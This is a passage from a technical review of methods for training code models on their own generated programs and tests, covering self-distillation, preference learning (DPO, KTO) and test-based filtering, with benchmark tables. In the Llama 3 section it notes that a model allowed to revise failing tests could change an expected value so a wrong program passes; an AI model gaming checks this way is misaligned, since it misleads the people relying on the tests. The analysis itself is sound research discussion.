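One way to avoid self-written tests is to start with the code. In *InverseCoder*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) had a model write instructions that existing programs would satisfy. They argue that describing code is easier than writing it. On MBPP+, one of their 7-billion-parameter models wrote a correct program for 62.4% of the problems. When it described the reference programs instead, GPT-4 turned 74.3% of the descriptions back into working code. GPT-4's own skill contributes to the 74.3%, but human programmers who wrote code from the descriptions for 30 problems succeeded 86.7% of the time.

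The method starts with an instruction-tuned model and the data it was trained on, about 110,000 pairs that GPT-4 had written. The researchers extract the code from these pairs, and the model writes ten new instructions for each program. No test runs. The model answers whether the program is a correct solution to each instruction, and the score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no":

$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{YES}}}}{e^{z_{\text{YES}}} + e^{z_{\text{NO}}}}$$

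Here $z$ is the model's raw output for each of the two words. For each program, the researchers keep the instruction with the highest score, which gives about 90,000 new pairs. They train the base model first on these pairs and then on the original data from GPT-4.

The improvement over training on GPT-4's data alone was small but consistent, at 3.1 to 3.7 points on HumanEval+ across three models. With CodeLlama-Python-7B as the base model, the score rose from 68.9% to 72.0%. Wu and colleagues also applied the StarCoder2-Instruct method to this base model, which gave 66.5% and took 80 hours instead of 4. But their own method has an important advantage in this comparison, because GPT-4 wrote its training programs. GPT-4 also wrote the programs for an experiment in which the base model wrote all the instructions itself and improved from 35.4% to 50.6%.

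Two control experiments help in judging SelfCodeAlign. In one, the model wrote a single instruction per program, which the researchers used without any selection, and the score was 71.3%. In the other, they picked one of ten instructions at random, and the score was 68.3%. These procedures are almost the same, yet their results differ by five problems, nearly as many as the six-problem difference made by SelfCodeAlign's test filter.

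Replacing GPT-4's programs with ones that the model wrote itself lowered the score from 72.0% to 68.9%, so much of the method's success came from the existing code. Repeating the procedure with the improved model brought no significant gain. Wu and colleagues see this as a case of model collapse, the decline that can occur when models train repeatedly on their own output. But the scores levelled off rather than fell, and a simpler explanation is that the second round used the same programs, so the model had little new to learn.

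## Simple self-distillation: training on a model's own untested code

SelfCodeAlign's base model learned a lot even from randomly chosen answers, three quarters of which had failed their tests, probably because it still had to learn what an answer looks like. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) at Apple asked whether untested code can also help models that already know this. They fine-tuned six instruction-tuned models from Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI, each on programs it had written itself, without running the programs or having another model judge them. All six models got better at programming contest problems, one by 12.9 points.

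### One sample per problem

Simple self-distillation (SSD) starts from a list of problems. Zhang and colleagues used about 10,000 contest problems from a public collection, without solutions or tests. The model wrote one solution to each. The researchers removed only empty responses and one-line stubs, then ran ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the rest.

The important choice is how to sample the solutions. A language model gives every possible next token a probability $p(v)$, and two kinds of setting change these probabilities before the model picks a token. The temperature $T$ makes them more even (above 1) or more uneven (below 1). Truncation removes unlikely tokens altogether: top-k keeps the $k$ most likely ones, and top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. If $S$ is the set of tokens that survive, the model picks token $v$ from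 $S$ with probability

$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_{u \in S} p(u)^{1/T}}$$

The researchers sampled the training programs from Qwen3-30B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 30 billion parameters, at a temperature of 1.6, a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.8. The recommended temperature for this model is 0.7.

Without such changes, the method would teach the model nothing on average. Training on a token raises its probability, but if the tokens come from the model's own unchanged distribution, the expected update is zero:

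$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(v)\right] = \sum_v p_\theta(v)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(v)}{p_\theta(v)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_v p_\theta(v) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning avoids this because the tests remove some of the programs. SSD avoids it by training the model towards $q$ instead of $p$.

### Results on contest problems

The main benchmark was version 6 of LiveCodeBench, with 131 problems published between February and May 2025. Version 5 has 374 slightly older problems. The "Thinking" models and GPT-OSS write out long reasoning before they answer.

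| Model | v6, pass@1 | v6 hard problems, pass@5 | v5, pass@1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 → 16.2 | 0.8 → 3.3 | 12.7 → 13.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 → 41.5 | 16.5 → 34.1 | 34.3 → 45.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 → 55.3 | 31.1 → 54.1 | 45.8 → 54.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 → 57.8 | 45.8 → 53.1 | 59.6 → 63.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 → 68.2 | 59.7 → 65.8 | 69.1 → 69.9 |
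| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 → 74.4 | 73.7 → 77.7 | 67.6 → 70.7 |

Qwen3-30B-Instruct improved most. Its pass@1 rose by 6.5 points on easy problems, 14.2 on medium and 15.3 on hard. Its overall pass@5 rose more than its pass@1, from 53.5% to 71.6%, so the model was not only repeating its most likely answer more often. In *DeepSeekMath*, by contrast, reinforcement learning left pass@k about the same.

The reported gain of 5.3 points for GPT-OSS-20B is doubtful. Its score changed by +3.3 points on easy problems, −0.8 on medium ones and +1.7 on hard ones, and a weighted average of these can't exceed +3.3. The gain of 3.1 points on version 5 is probably a better guide.

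Changing the original model's sampling settings without training helped less than SSD, even though SSD itself works by changing sampling settings. Zhang and colleagues tried a range of temperatures on the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct, and its pass@1 stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%. The SSD-trained model beat the best of these results by 11.8 points. For the other three Qwen models, the advantage over the best untrained setting was 5.8, 2.2 and 1.1 points.

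The researchers also used LiveCodeBench v6 to search for good SSD settings, so tuning to those 131 problems may have inflated the gains there. The 8.5-point improvement on v5 suggests that most of the effect is real, at least for Qwen3-30B-Instruct.

### Little change on other tasks

Zhang and colleagues then tested five of the models on other tasks without further training. These included AIME, a mathematics competition, and CruxEval, which tests whether a model understands code it is given, for example by having it predict what a function will return.

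| Model | HumanEval, Python | HumanEval, shell | AIME 2024 | CruxEval, outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 65.2 → 67.1 | 25.3 → 29.1 | 4.7 → 0.3 | 5.9 → 10.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 87.8 → 88.4 | 47.5 → 31.7 | 61.3 → 55.0 | 77.6 → 77.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86.0 → 87.2 | 41.1 → 38.6 | 85.0 → 84.3 | 39.5 → 49.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 95.1 → 94.5 | 51.3 → 50.6 | 77.3 → 78.9 | 82.9 → 81.1 |
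| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 94.5 → 95.1 | 52.5 → 50.6 | 91.3 → 90.6 | 92.4 → 91.6 |

The two 30B models stayed within about two points of their original scores, but the smaller ones had some clear losses. Qwen3-4B-Instruct lost a third of its score on shell scripts and 6.3 points on AIME. Llama's AIME score, already very low, fell almost to zero, partly because the model often answered with a block of code when the question asked for a number.

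The gains on contest problems hardly carried over to short Python functions. No model's HumanEval score changed by more than about three problems out of 164. The 30B models already scored near the maximum, but the Llama model had plenty of room to improve. SelfCodeAlign, by contrast, produced a large gain on short functions and a small one on contest problems. In both cases the models improved most on tasks like those they had trained on.

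It is unclear whether SSD helps models repair real software. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline for this kind of work in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, but they sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, where the expected update is zero. Their own method, which trains on a different kind of unfiltered text, was more successful. After each repair attempt, successful or not, the model explains what happened and is trained only on that explanation. This raised Qwen3.5-4B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 44.2% to 49.2%. However, the model runs code during its attempts, so it also learns from execution.

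### Why one temperature cannot serve every token

Here is another way to write the running example.

```python
def second_largest(xs):
    values = sorted(set(xs))
    return values[-2]
```

When the model begins the body of the function, it can sort the list, loop through it while tracking the two largest numbers, or remove the maximum and find the maximum of the rest. Zhang and colleagues call such a position a fork. Once the model has written `return values[-`, only `2` is right, because `1` would return the largest number. They call this a lock. Even at a lock, the model gives some probability to many wrong tokens.

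A high temperature helps at forks because the model tries approaches it would otherwise neglect, some of which may work where its usual approach fails. At locks, the same temperature makes mistakes more likely. A low temperature has the opposite effects, but the user has to choose one temperature for the whole program.

This example uses invented numbers to show how SSD could get around this. Suppose that at a lock, the original model gives the right token a probability of 90% and ten wrong tokens 1% each. At a fork, it gives three approaches 50%, 34% and 16%, and only the third one works. Top-p is 0.8 throughout. The last column assumes that the model has trained on its own samples drawn at temperature 1.5 and imitates them perfectly.

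| Chance of choosing | Original, temperature 1 | Original, temperature 1.5 | After SSD, temperature 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the right token at the lock | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| the third approach at the fork | 0% | 21% | 21% |

At temperature 1, truncation removes every wrong token at the lock, but it also removes the only approach that works at the fork. At temperature 1.5, that approach survives, but so do four of the wrong tokens, and a program with 20 such locks would have a 3% chance of getting all of them right. After training, the model's probabilities match those of the samples, so the right token now has 83%. Because this is above the 80% cut-off, truncation at temperature 1 removes all the remaining wrong tokens. At the fork, the two likelier approaches add up to 79%, just under the cut-off, so truncation keeps the third, which is the one that works.

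No single temperature does this for the original model, because the lock needs a temperature below about 1.2 and the fork needs one above about 1.4. A different cut-off would solve this small example, but a real program has many positions with differently shaped probability distributions, and the same temperature and cut-off have to work for all of them.

The real models show signs of the same effect. After SSD, Qwen3-30B-Instruct put more of its probability on the top few tokens, but when the temperature was raised, more tokens survived truncation than in the original model. Usually only one token survived in the original, which would also explain why changing its temperature made so little difference.

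### Training on gibberish

If this explanation is right, the programs hardly need to be correct. Zhang and colleagues tested this by sampling from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at temperature 2 without truncation. About 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, and many that began sensibly turned into a jumble of languages halfway through. Training the model on these outputs still raised its score on LiveCodeBench v6 by 5.7 points, to 48.1%. This was the best result from many combinations of checkpoint and temperature, but several similar combinations came within one or two points.

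The experiment is strong evidence that SSD does not depend mainly on learning from correct programs. It fits the lock-and-fork explanation less well than it may seem to. By the researchers' analysis, a model that perfectly imitated untruncated samples would behave like the original model at a higher temperature. The original model scored at most 43.5% at the temperatures tested, so either the temperature search stopped too low (the matching temperatures are roughly 1.6 to 2.2) or something else contributed to the gain.

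Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), from Cambridge and Fudan universities, got a worse result with SSD in *SPECTRUM*. They applied similar settings to a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on 291 tasks from MBPP. They repeated the sampling and training five times, and pass@1 on other MBPP tasks fell by 1.85 points, to 36.0%. When they used ordinary sampling settings instead, training on the model's own output raised pass@1 from 37.9% to 41.3%. But among 64 samples per task, the average number of structurally different correct programs fell from 12.8 to 8.5, and pass@64 dropped from 72.0% to 70.4%.

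Long and colleagues trained each version only once and tested them all at one temperature, whereas the Apple team used different settings for each model. Even so, the result suggests that SSD's settings do not transfer automatically to other models and tasks.

### Llama 3: a model that its own data did not help

Two years earlier, Meta had reported a failure with self-generated data in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The two smaller models improved significantly when trained on code written by a larger one, but training the 405B model on its own data was "not helpful (and can even degrade performance)". The paper gives no scores for this experiment.

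Their remedy was execution feedback. Llama 3 wrote about a million programming dialogues in the following way.

1. **Problems.** The model sees a random snippet of code and writes a programming problem inspired by it. This is the idea behind OSS-Instruct, here without an outside teacher.
2. **Solutions.** The model solves the problem in a given language. The prompt includes general rules of good programming and asks the model to explain its thinking in comments.
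3. **Static checks.** A parser and a linter, which are tools that examine code without running it, look for syntax errors, missing imports, uninitialised variables and poor style.
4. **Tests.** The model writes unit tests, and a computer runs them with the solution in a container.
5. **Revision.** If a check fails, the model sees the problem, its faulty solution and the error output, and tries again. After a failed test, it may change either the code or the test.

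Only dialogues that pass every check go into the training set. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and passed after revision. The researchers repeated the process for several rounds, using the improved model from each round to write the data for the next.

This pipeline tries to repair failing answers, which SelfCodeAlign discards, so it keeps more of the difficult problems. However, letting the model change the tests is risky. In the running example, the wrong program returns 3 for `[3, 3, 1]` and fails a test that expects 1. The model could change the expected value to 3, and the wrong program would then enter the training set marked as passing. Meta's researchers acknowledge that their checks only approximate correctness.

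The complete synthetic dataset had over 2.7 million examples. About 1.2 million came from a separate method for skills such as documentation and explanation, where running code is a poor test of quality. For example, the model documents a piece of code, tries to rebuild the code from the documentation alone, and judges how well the result matches the original. The dataset also included programs translated from common languages such as Python into less common ones such as PHP. The researchers checked these translations by parsing, compiling and running them.

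Answers to ordinary user requests often contain code fragments that cannot run, so the Llama 3 researchers had earlier versions of the model judge the answers' correctness and style. Keeping only the answers that met both criteria at first lowered benchmark scores, because it removed too many of the hard requests. The researchers fixed this by revising the answers to the hardest requests until these met both criteria.

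### Self-Verified Distillation: checking by prompt

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, studied whether a model can filter its own programs without running them. They used three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 9,168 programming questions. The model writes eight solutions per question and then checks each one with a series of prompts:

- **Cycle consistency.** The model reads only the solution and guesses what the question was. It then compares its guess with the real question.
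- **Factual errors.** The model looks for false statements, calculation errors and faulty logic.
- **Correctness.** The model decides whether the solution completely answers the question.

Each check runs five times, and a solution must pass every time. Cycle consistency takes two calls to the model, so the full procedure needs up to 20 calls per solution. If several solutions pass, the first goes into the training set.

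Cycle consistency might catch misreadings that a self-written test would share, because the model first interprets the program without seeing the question. Given the wrong program from the running example, the model might guess that the task was to return the next-to-last item of a sorted list, then notice that the question asked for distinct numbers. But the same model makes all the judgements, and Lee and Liang warn that it can still accept wrong solutions and reinforce its own systematic mistakes.

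| Model | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 9.0 → 11.3 | 10.1 → 11.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.1 → 49.0 | 37.5 → 41.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.6 → 42.8 | 32.4 → 38.2 |

The average gain for Qwen3-4B is 4.2 points. The paper's abstract gives 8.3 points for coding, the sum of the gains on the two benchmarks. When Lee and Liang trained the same model on its own unfiltered code, its scores fell to 43.0% and 36.4%. In mathematics and science, training on unfiltered answers improved the model on every benchmark they tried, although filtered answers usually worked better.

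More checking did not always help. With one solution per question and three rounds of checks, Qwen3-4B scored 49.3% and 41.4%, about the same as with the full procedure, which takes far more compute. With four solutions and one round, it scored 44.8% and 35.2%, no better than the original model. Differences of a point or two between these settings therefore mean little. Lee and Liang did not compare their prompts with running tests, so it is unknown how much accuracy a model loses by not executing the code.

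### What could explain the conflict

Training on unfiltered code helped all six models in the Apple study, but elsewhere it did not help Llama 3 405B and slightly harmed Qwen3-4B. The studies differ in so many ways that any explanation for the conflicting results is partly conjecture.

Sampling settings are the most obvious possible explanation. Meta's researchers don't report the settings for their failed experiment. If they sampled close to temperature 1 with little truncation, the expected update would have been near zero, which would fit their description of the training as "not helpful". Lee and Liang used a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95, which sharpens the probabilities instead of spreading them out. However, the small model in *SPECTRUM* showed the opposite pattern, improving with ordinary settings and getting worse with SSD's, so sampling settings can't be the whole explanation.

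The models' earlier training may also affect how much SSD helps. The original Qwen3-30B-Instruct usually had only one token left after truncation, even at higher temperatures. Earlier training may have put too much probability on its top token, and SSD may have partly undone this. If so, SSD would help less with a model whose probabilities were still spread out. This is speculation, but applying SSD to the same model at several stages of its training would test it.

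The kind of problem could also matter. The Apple team used existing contest problems, which are usually precise and solvable. In the pipeline Meta describes, Llama 3 wrote its own problems. If the failed experiment used similar ones, some may have been unclear or impossible. Training on confident answers to such problems could harm the model, and a test filter would remove many of these examples. In SelfCodeAlign, clearer tasks raised the score more than the test filter did.

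Size alone is a weaker explanation. Of the two Qwen Instruct models, the 30B gained more from SSD on LiveCodeBench v6, but the 4B gained more on v5, so that pair shows no clear trend with size. However, nobody in these studies tried SSD on a model nearly as large as Llama 3 405B.

SSD shows that a model can improve at programming without execution feedback, but not that the feedback is useless. Measuring what tests add would require training the same model twice, once on all the samples and once on only those that pass the tests. Tests would probably help, since *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) reports gains that rise steadily with the share of correct programs in the training data.

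## PLUM and DSTC: learning to prefer programs that pass tests

SelfCodeAlign throws away answers that fail their tests. PLUM and DSTC, two systems from 2024, use such failures for preference learning. The model being trained writes programs and learns to prefer those that pass tests over those that fail. GPT-4 writes the tests in PLUM, while in DSTC the model writes them itself.

### What a failed program adds

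In the running example, both programs begin with `return sorted(`. The correct one continues with `set(xs)` and the wrong one with `xs`. Fine-tuning on the correct program also makes the shared beginning more likely, which can make the wrong program more likely too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model writes `return sorted(` 40% of the time, then continues with `set(`, which is right, in 25% of those cases and with `xs`, which is wrong, in 70%. Fine-tuning raises the chance of `return sorted(` to 60%. After that opening, the chance of `set(` rises to 35% and the chance of `xs` falls to 60%. The overall chance of starting the right program rises from 10% to 21%, but the chance of starting the wrong one also rises, from 28% to 36%.

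In *CodeDPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) found that as they fine-tuned Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, on correct programs, the probability of incorrect ones rose as well.

DPO avoids part of the problem because it compares the two programs' log-ratios. The tokens before the programs diverge contribute the same amount to both, so they cancel, leaving only the choice between `set(xs)` and `xs` and whatever follows it. The failed program also provides information about where the model goes wrong, which filtering discards.

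A false negative, where a bad test rejects a correct program, does more harm in preference learning than in filtering. Filtering only loses one example, but preference learning trains the model to avoid a correct answer.

### How PLUM collects its data

*PLUM* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2024) used only the instructions, not the answers, from three existing collections: OSS-Instruct, Evol-Instruct and ShareGPT, a set of users' conversations with ChatGPT. The method worked as follows.

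1. GPT-4 reads an instruction and writes a reference solution, starter code with the required function name, and tests.
2. A computer runs the reference solution on the tests, and the researchers drop the pair if they disagree. This self-consistency check kept 64% of the pairs for OSS-Instruct, 46% for ShareGPT and 42% for Evol-Instruct.
3. The model being trained writes 20 programs for each instruction, or 50 for Evol-Instruct.
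4. The researchers remove programs that do not run at all. Those that pass every test become preferred examples, and those that fail at least one become rejected examples. If no program passes, they drop the instruction.
5. The model trains on these examples with DPO or with a related method called KTO.

The reference solution is used only to check the tests and is not included in the training data. Like SelfCodeAlign's filter, the check misses mistakes that a solution and its tests share. It also leaves only three to five tests per instruction, and the paper does not measure how often these tests pass an incorrect program or fail a correct one.

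PLUM needs little data. The researchers used random subsets of at most 1,500 instructions per collection and trained each model on a single graphics processor.

### KTO: learning from single verdicts

DPO needs pairs of programs, but a test marks each program separately as passing or failing. If 18 of 20 programs pass, DPO can form only two pairs without reusing a failing program. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that learns from each program separately. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

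Let $r$ be a program's log-ratio, as in the DPO loss. The KTO loss for one program is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\left[1-\sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big)\right] & \text{if it passes}\\ \lambda_U\left[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big)\right] & \text{if it fails}\end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the current model and the reference model. In practice, one estimates it by pairing each task in a batch with an answer to a different task, averaging the log-ratios and replacing a negative average with zero. A passing program's log-probability has to rise by more than $z_0$ before its loss falls below the starting value. Making all text more likely also raises $z_0$, so it does not lower the loss.

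The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ correct for an imbalance between passing and failing programs. With one passing program for every ten failing ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving each passing program 10 to 15 times the weight of a failing one. In one experiment with a chat model, they discarded 90% of the good examples, and KTO still did better than DPO did with all of them.

KTO also treats suspicious examples differently, such as a passing program that has become very unlikely during training. In DPO, the more strongly the model ranks a pair in the wrong order, the more that pair changes the model. In KTO, an example's effect fades towards zero as its log-ratio becomes extreme. This helps if the verdict was wrong, but if the program is correct and merely hard to learn, the model learns almost nothing from a useful example. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore suggest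 DPO for paired data with little noise, and KTO for noisy data or single verdicts.

As with DPO, the loss can fall even if the passing program becomes less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, both weights at 1 and $z_0$ at 0, every program starts with a loss of 0.5. The average loss falls to 0.475 if the log-ratio is +1 for a passing program and −1 for a failing one. It falls to almost the same value if the log-ratio is −1 for the passing program and −3 for the failing one.

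### PLUM against a filter

PLUM compared both methods with rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the same passing programs that KTO used. All six models in the table had already been instruction-tuned, and the training data came from OSS-Instruct. Each cell gives 2024 pass@1 scores on HumanEval+, then on MBPP+.

| Model | Before | Rejection sampling | PLUM with DPO | PLUM with KTO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
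| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct | 71.3 / 65.6 | 66.5 / 64.9 | 76.8 / 65.9 | 76.8 / 67.9 |
| CodeQwen1.5-Chat | 78.7 / 67.2 | 81.1 / 67.9 | 81.1 / 70.2 | 81.1 / 69.0 |
| Magicoder-DS | 60.4 / 61.9 | 62.2 / 62.2 | 61.6 / 63.7 | 65.9 / 66.7 |
| Magicoder-S-DS | 70.7 / 64.4 | 69.5 / 64.4 | 73.8 / 64.7 | 73.8 / 69.3 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, on DeepSeek-Coder | 72.0 / 63.7 | 72.0 / 63.7 | 76.2 / 66.4 | 76.2 / 66.4 |
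| OpenCodeInterpreter, on CodeLlama | 65.2 / 55.4 | 56.7 / 52.6 | 65.2 / 55.9 | 67.7 / 55.4 |

KTO raised the HumanEval+ scores of all six models, while rejection sampling raised two and lowered three. DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct, for example, lost eight HumanEval+ problems with rejection sampling and gained nine with KTO. The CodeLlama version of OpenCodeInterpreter gained only four problems on HumanEval+ with KTO and none on MBPP+.

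Training on failed programs probably explains much of this difference, but not necessarily all of it. DPO and KTO also measure every change against the original model, while the rejection-sampling loss does not. The CodeLlama model lost 8.5 points with rejection sampling, which looks more like the result of unrestrained fine-tuning than of missing negative examples.

KTO did at least as well as DPO in most comparisons. For DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct, the paper reports an average of 77.4 for DPO, which puts it ahead of KTO, but DPO's four benchmark scores average 74.9, below KTO's 76.2.

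PLUM also worked on base models. With ShareGPT instructions, it raised CodeQwen's base model from 45.7% to 67.1% on HumanEval+, the same score SelfCodeAlign reached with 74,000 self-generated pairs. PLUM used far fewer instructions but depended on GPT-4 for the tests.

### Which failures are useful

A program that does not run is also a failure, and it is easy to collect. PLUM also tested a variant that used only such programs as rejected examples and kept the same preferred examples. In most cases this variant worked less well than the standard method, and sometimes it left the model worse than before training. A syntax error reveals little about the task, so the model could learn to avoid broken syntax and still forget to remove duplicates.

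Artificial bugs gave even worse results. The researchers took passing programs and automatically swapped arguments, replaced operators or shifted loop limits by one. Training against these altered copies lowered the average scores of all four models by 0.3 to 4.9 points. The altered programs ran, but their mistakes were not ones the models tended to make.

Real mistakes by other models were a better substitute. Magicoder-DS averaged 67.0 to 68.6 across the four benchmarks when other models wrote the training programs, compared with 70.9 when it wrote them itself. For the other three models, on-policy data had only a small advantage, with the best outside source coming within 0.3 points of the model's own programs.

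Research outside programming suggests the same. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that plausible but wrong answers are much more effective in training than other negative examples. The model's own programs that run but give incorrect results are examples of this kind. Negative examples may not be enough on their own, though. In reinforcement learning experiments, *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that failures alone could train models already strong in a domain, but that weaker models learned better from successes alone.

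Much of a failed answer can also be correct. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model only on mathematics solutions with wrong final answers. It scored 41.7% on the AIME 2024 competition, compared with 52.8% after training on the same number of correct solutions and 10.0% for the standard instruction-tuned version. SelfCodeAlign's model likewise improved when trained only on failing answers. Preference learning on whole programs penalises the correct parts of a failed program along with the mistake.

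### Contest problems and repeated rounds

PLUM's training tasks were mostly ordinary programming requests, but all five models tested on LiveCodeBench improved. Magicoder-DS improved from 14.0% to 25.8%, while the other four gained only 0.4 to 2.9 points. OpenCodeInterpreter on DeepSeek-Coder raised its overall score from 21.9% to 22.3%, but its score on easy problems fell from 49.6% to 45.8%.

Transfer in the other direction, from competition problems to short functions, failed. The researchers repeated the procedure with Code Contests, a collection of competition problems. Although the collection comes with tests, training on it left two Magicoder models' average scores on short functions within 0.1 points of where they began. The researchers suggest that difficult edge cases distract a model from learning the basics.

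In the experiments described so far, the model wrote all its programs before training. PLUM can also work online, where it trains on one batch of instructions and then uses the updated model to write programs for the next. The researchers tested the online version on problems from the programming site LeetCode.

| Training | CodeQwen1.5-Chat | Magicoder-DS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.9 | 19.4 |
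| DPO, one round | 36.7 | 22.2 |
| DPO, online | 37.2 | 23.3 |
| KTO, one round | 35.6 | 22.8 |
| KTO, online | 37.2 | 22.8 |

The scores imply a benchmark of about 180 problems, so online training added between zero and three solved problems. That is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that online training is better.

### DSTC: choosing among unreliable tests

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) removed GPT-4 from the process in *DSTC*. Their main model was StarCoder2-15B-Instruct, which was trained with the earlier version of SelfCodeAlign, and they reused the 50,000 instructions from its training data. All the answers in that data had passed their own tests, but only 48% counted as correct when the researchers checked them with a much larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2. The larger model can make mistakes too, but the figure suggests that many wrong programs pass a model's own tests.

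DSTC tries to find the more trustworthy verdicts. For each task, the model writes several programs and an equal number of tests, and a computer runs every program on every test. What the researchers call minimax selection then makes four choices:

1. The chosen program is the one that passes the most tests.
2. The chosen test is the hardest one that this program passes, meaning the one that the fewest programs pass.
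3. The rejected test is the easiest one that at least one program fails.
4. The rejected program is the one with the fewest passes among those that fail the rejected test.

Here is how this works in the running example, with a third program that returns the largest number. The third test is wrong.

| Program | `[1, 2, 3]` gives 2 | `[3, 3, 1]` gives 1 | `[4, 5]` gives 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
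| Right | pass | pass | fail |
| Forgets duplicates | pass | fail | fail |
| Returns the largest | fail | fail | pass |

DSTC pairs the correct program with the second test as the chosen example, and the program that returns the largest number with the first test as the rejected example. The wrong test has no effect because only one program passes it.

This protection depends on mistakes being rare or different from each other. If the second test expected 3 instead of 1, the right program would pass fewer tests than either of the others. The selection also favours obvious failures. Here it skips the program that forgets duplicates, which is almost correct, so the label is more reliable but the mistake may be less informative.

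The second part of DSTC joins each program and its test into one training text, with a sentence between them stating that the code should satisfy the assertions. The chosen program passes its test and the rejected program fails its test, so the joined text has a reliable label even if a test is bad or the chosen program is incorrect. The drawback is that the model partly learns which programs and tests belong together, while users normally ask only for a program.

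Liu and colleagues checked DSTC's preference pairs with tests from DeepSeek-Coder-V2. The chosen program passed and the rejected one failed in 36.9% of pairs, up from 26.2% in their baseline. The chosen program failed and the rejected one passed in less than 2%. Their other figures imply that both programs passed in 15% of pairs and both failed in about 46%, so DSTC often seems to rank one wrong program above another.

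The researchers also tested on BigCodeBench, whose tasks require calls to many different Python libraries. The table uses its plain-language instructions.

| Model and training | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench, hard | BigCodeBench, full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StarCoder2-15B-Instruct | 62.2 | 60.9 | 12.2 | 37.6 |
| + ordinary DPO | 62.2 | 62.2 | 12.2 | 38.1 |
| + DSTC with DPO | 66.5 | 61.9 | 12.8 | 37.9 |
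| + ordinary KTO | 54.3 | 61.2 | 8.1 | 38.1 |
| + DSTC with KTO | 66.5 | 61.4 | 14.2 | 38.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B-Instruct | 70.1 | 69.0 | 14.9 | 42.0 |
| + DSTC with DPO | 72.0 | 70.4 | 18.2 | 41.0 |

With DSTC, the smaller model solved seven more HumanEval+ problems and the larger one solved three more. Both gained about a point on MBPP+, but the larger model lost a point on the full BigCodeBench. Without DSTC, the smaller model solved 13 fewer HumanEval+ problems after KTO, while DPO left its score unchanged. If KTO coped better with noisy labels than DPO, one would expect the opposite. The drop with KTO also contrasts with PLUM, where KTO used GPT-4's tests and never lowered a HumanEval+ score.

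Minimax selection seems to matter more than joining. Without selection, DSTC with DPO scored 62.2% on HumanEval+, no better than the original model. Without joining, it scored 65.2% and did slightly better than full DSTC on MBPP+ and the full BigCodeBench. The paper calls both parts necessary, but the evidence for joining is a difference of two HumanEval+ problems and similarly small differences elsewhere.

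### CodeDPO: ranking programs and tests together

CodeDPO uses more of the results than DSTC's four choices do. Its authors had a model write 15 programs and 15 tests per task. Every program and test starts with a score of 1, and the scores then update each other, much as Google's PageRank algorithm ranks web pages by the rank of the pages that link to them:

$$s(c) \leftarrow (1-d)\,s(c) + d\sum_{t\,:\,c\text{ passes }t} s(t)$$

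Here $c$ is a program, $t$ is a test and $d$ is 0.85. The rule for tests is the same with the roles exchanged. In an example from the paper with $d = 0.5$, the first program passes tests 1 and 2, the second passes only test 1 and the third passes only test 3. After two rounds their scores are 2.69, 1.75 and 1. The second and third programs each pass one test, but the second ranks higher because the top-scoring program also passes test 1. Like DSTC, this method rewards agreement, so programs with a mistake shared by most programs and tests would rank highly.

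On HumanEval problems, CodeDPO's ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with actual correctness, compared with 0.77 for counting passed tests and 0.61 for requiring a program to pass all of them. Training on pairs from this ranking also improved DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B the most, raising its HumanEval+ score from 28.7% to 38.0%, compared with 31.1% for pairs from counting and 29.9% for pairs from the all-tests rule. But fine-tuning only on the top-ranked programs gave 35.4%, so learning from the rejected ones contributed less than a third of the gain.

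Zhang and colleagues describe the CodeDPO data as self-generated, but the generator was DeepSeek-Coder-V2, not the models they trained. By the usual meaning of the terms, this is distillation with a test-based ranking. The systems differ in who writes each part:

| System | Tasks | Programs | Tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PLUM | existing collections | model being trained | GPT-4 |
| DSTC, 15B | its own base model | model being trained | model being trained |
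| DSTC, 33B | StarCoder2-15B | model being trained | model being trained |
| CodeDPO | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 |

Only DSTC's 15B experiment comes close to using self-generated data throughout.

### Smaller gains and finer labels in 2026

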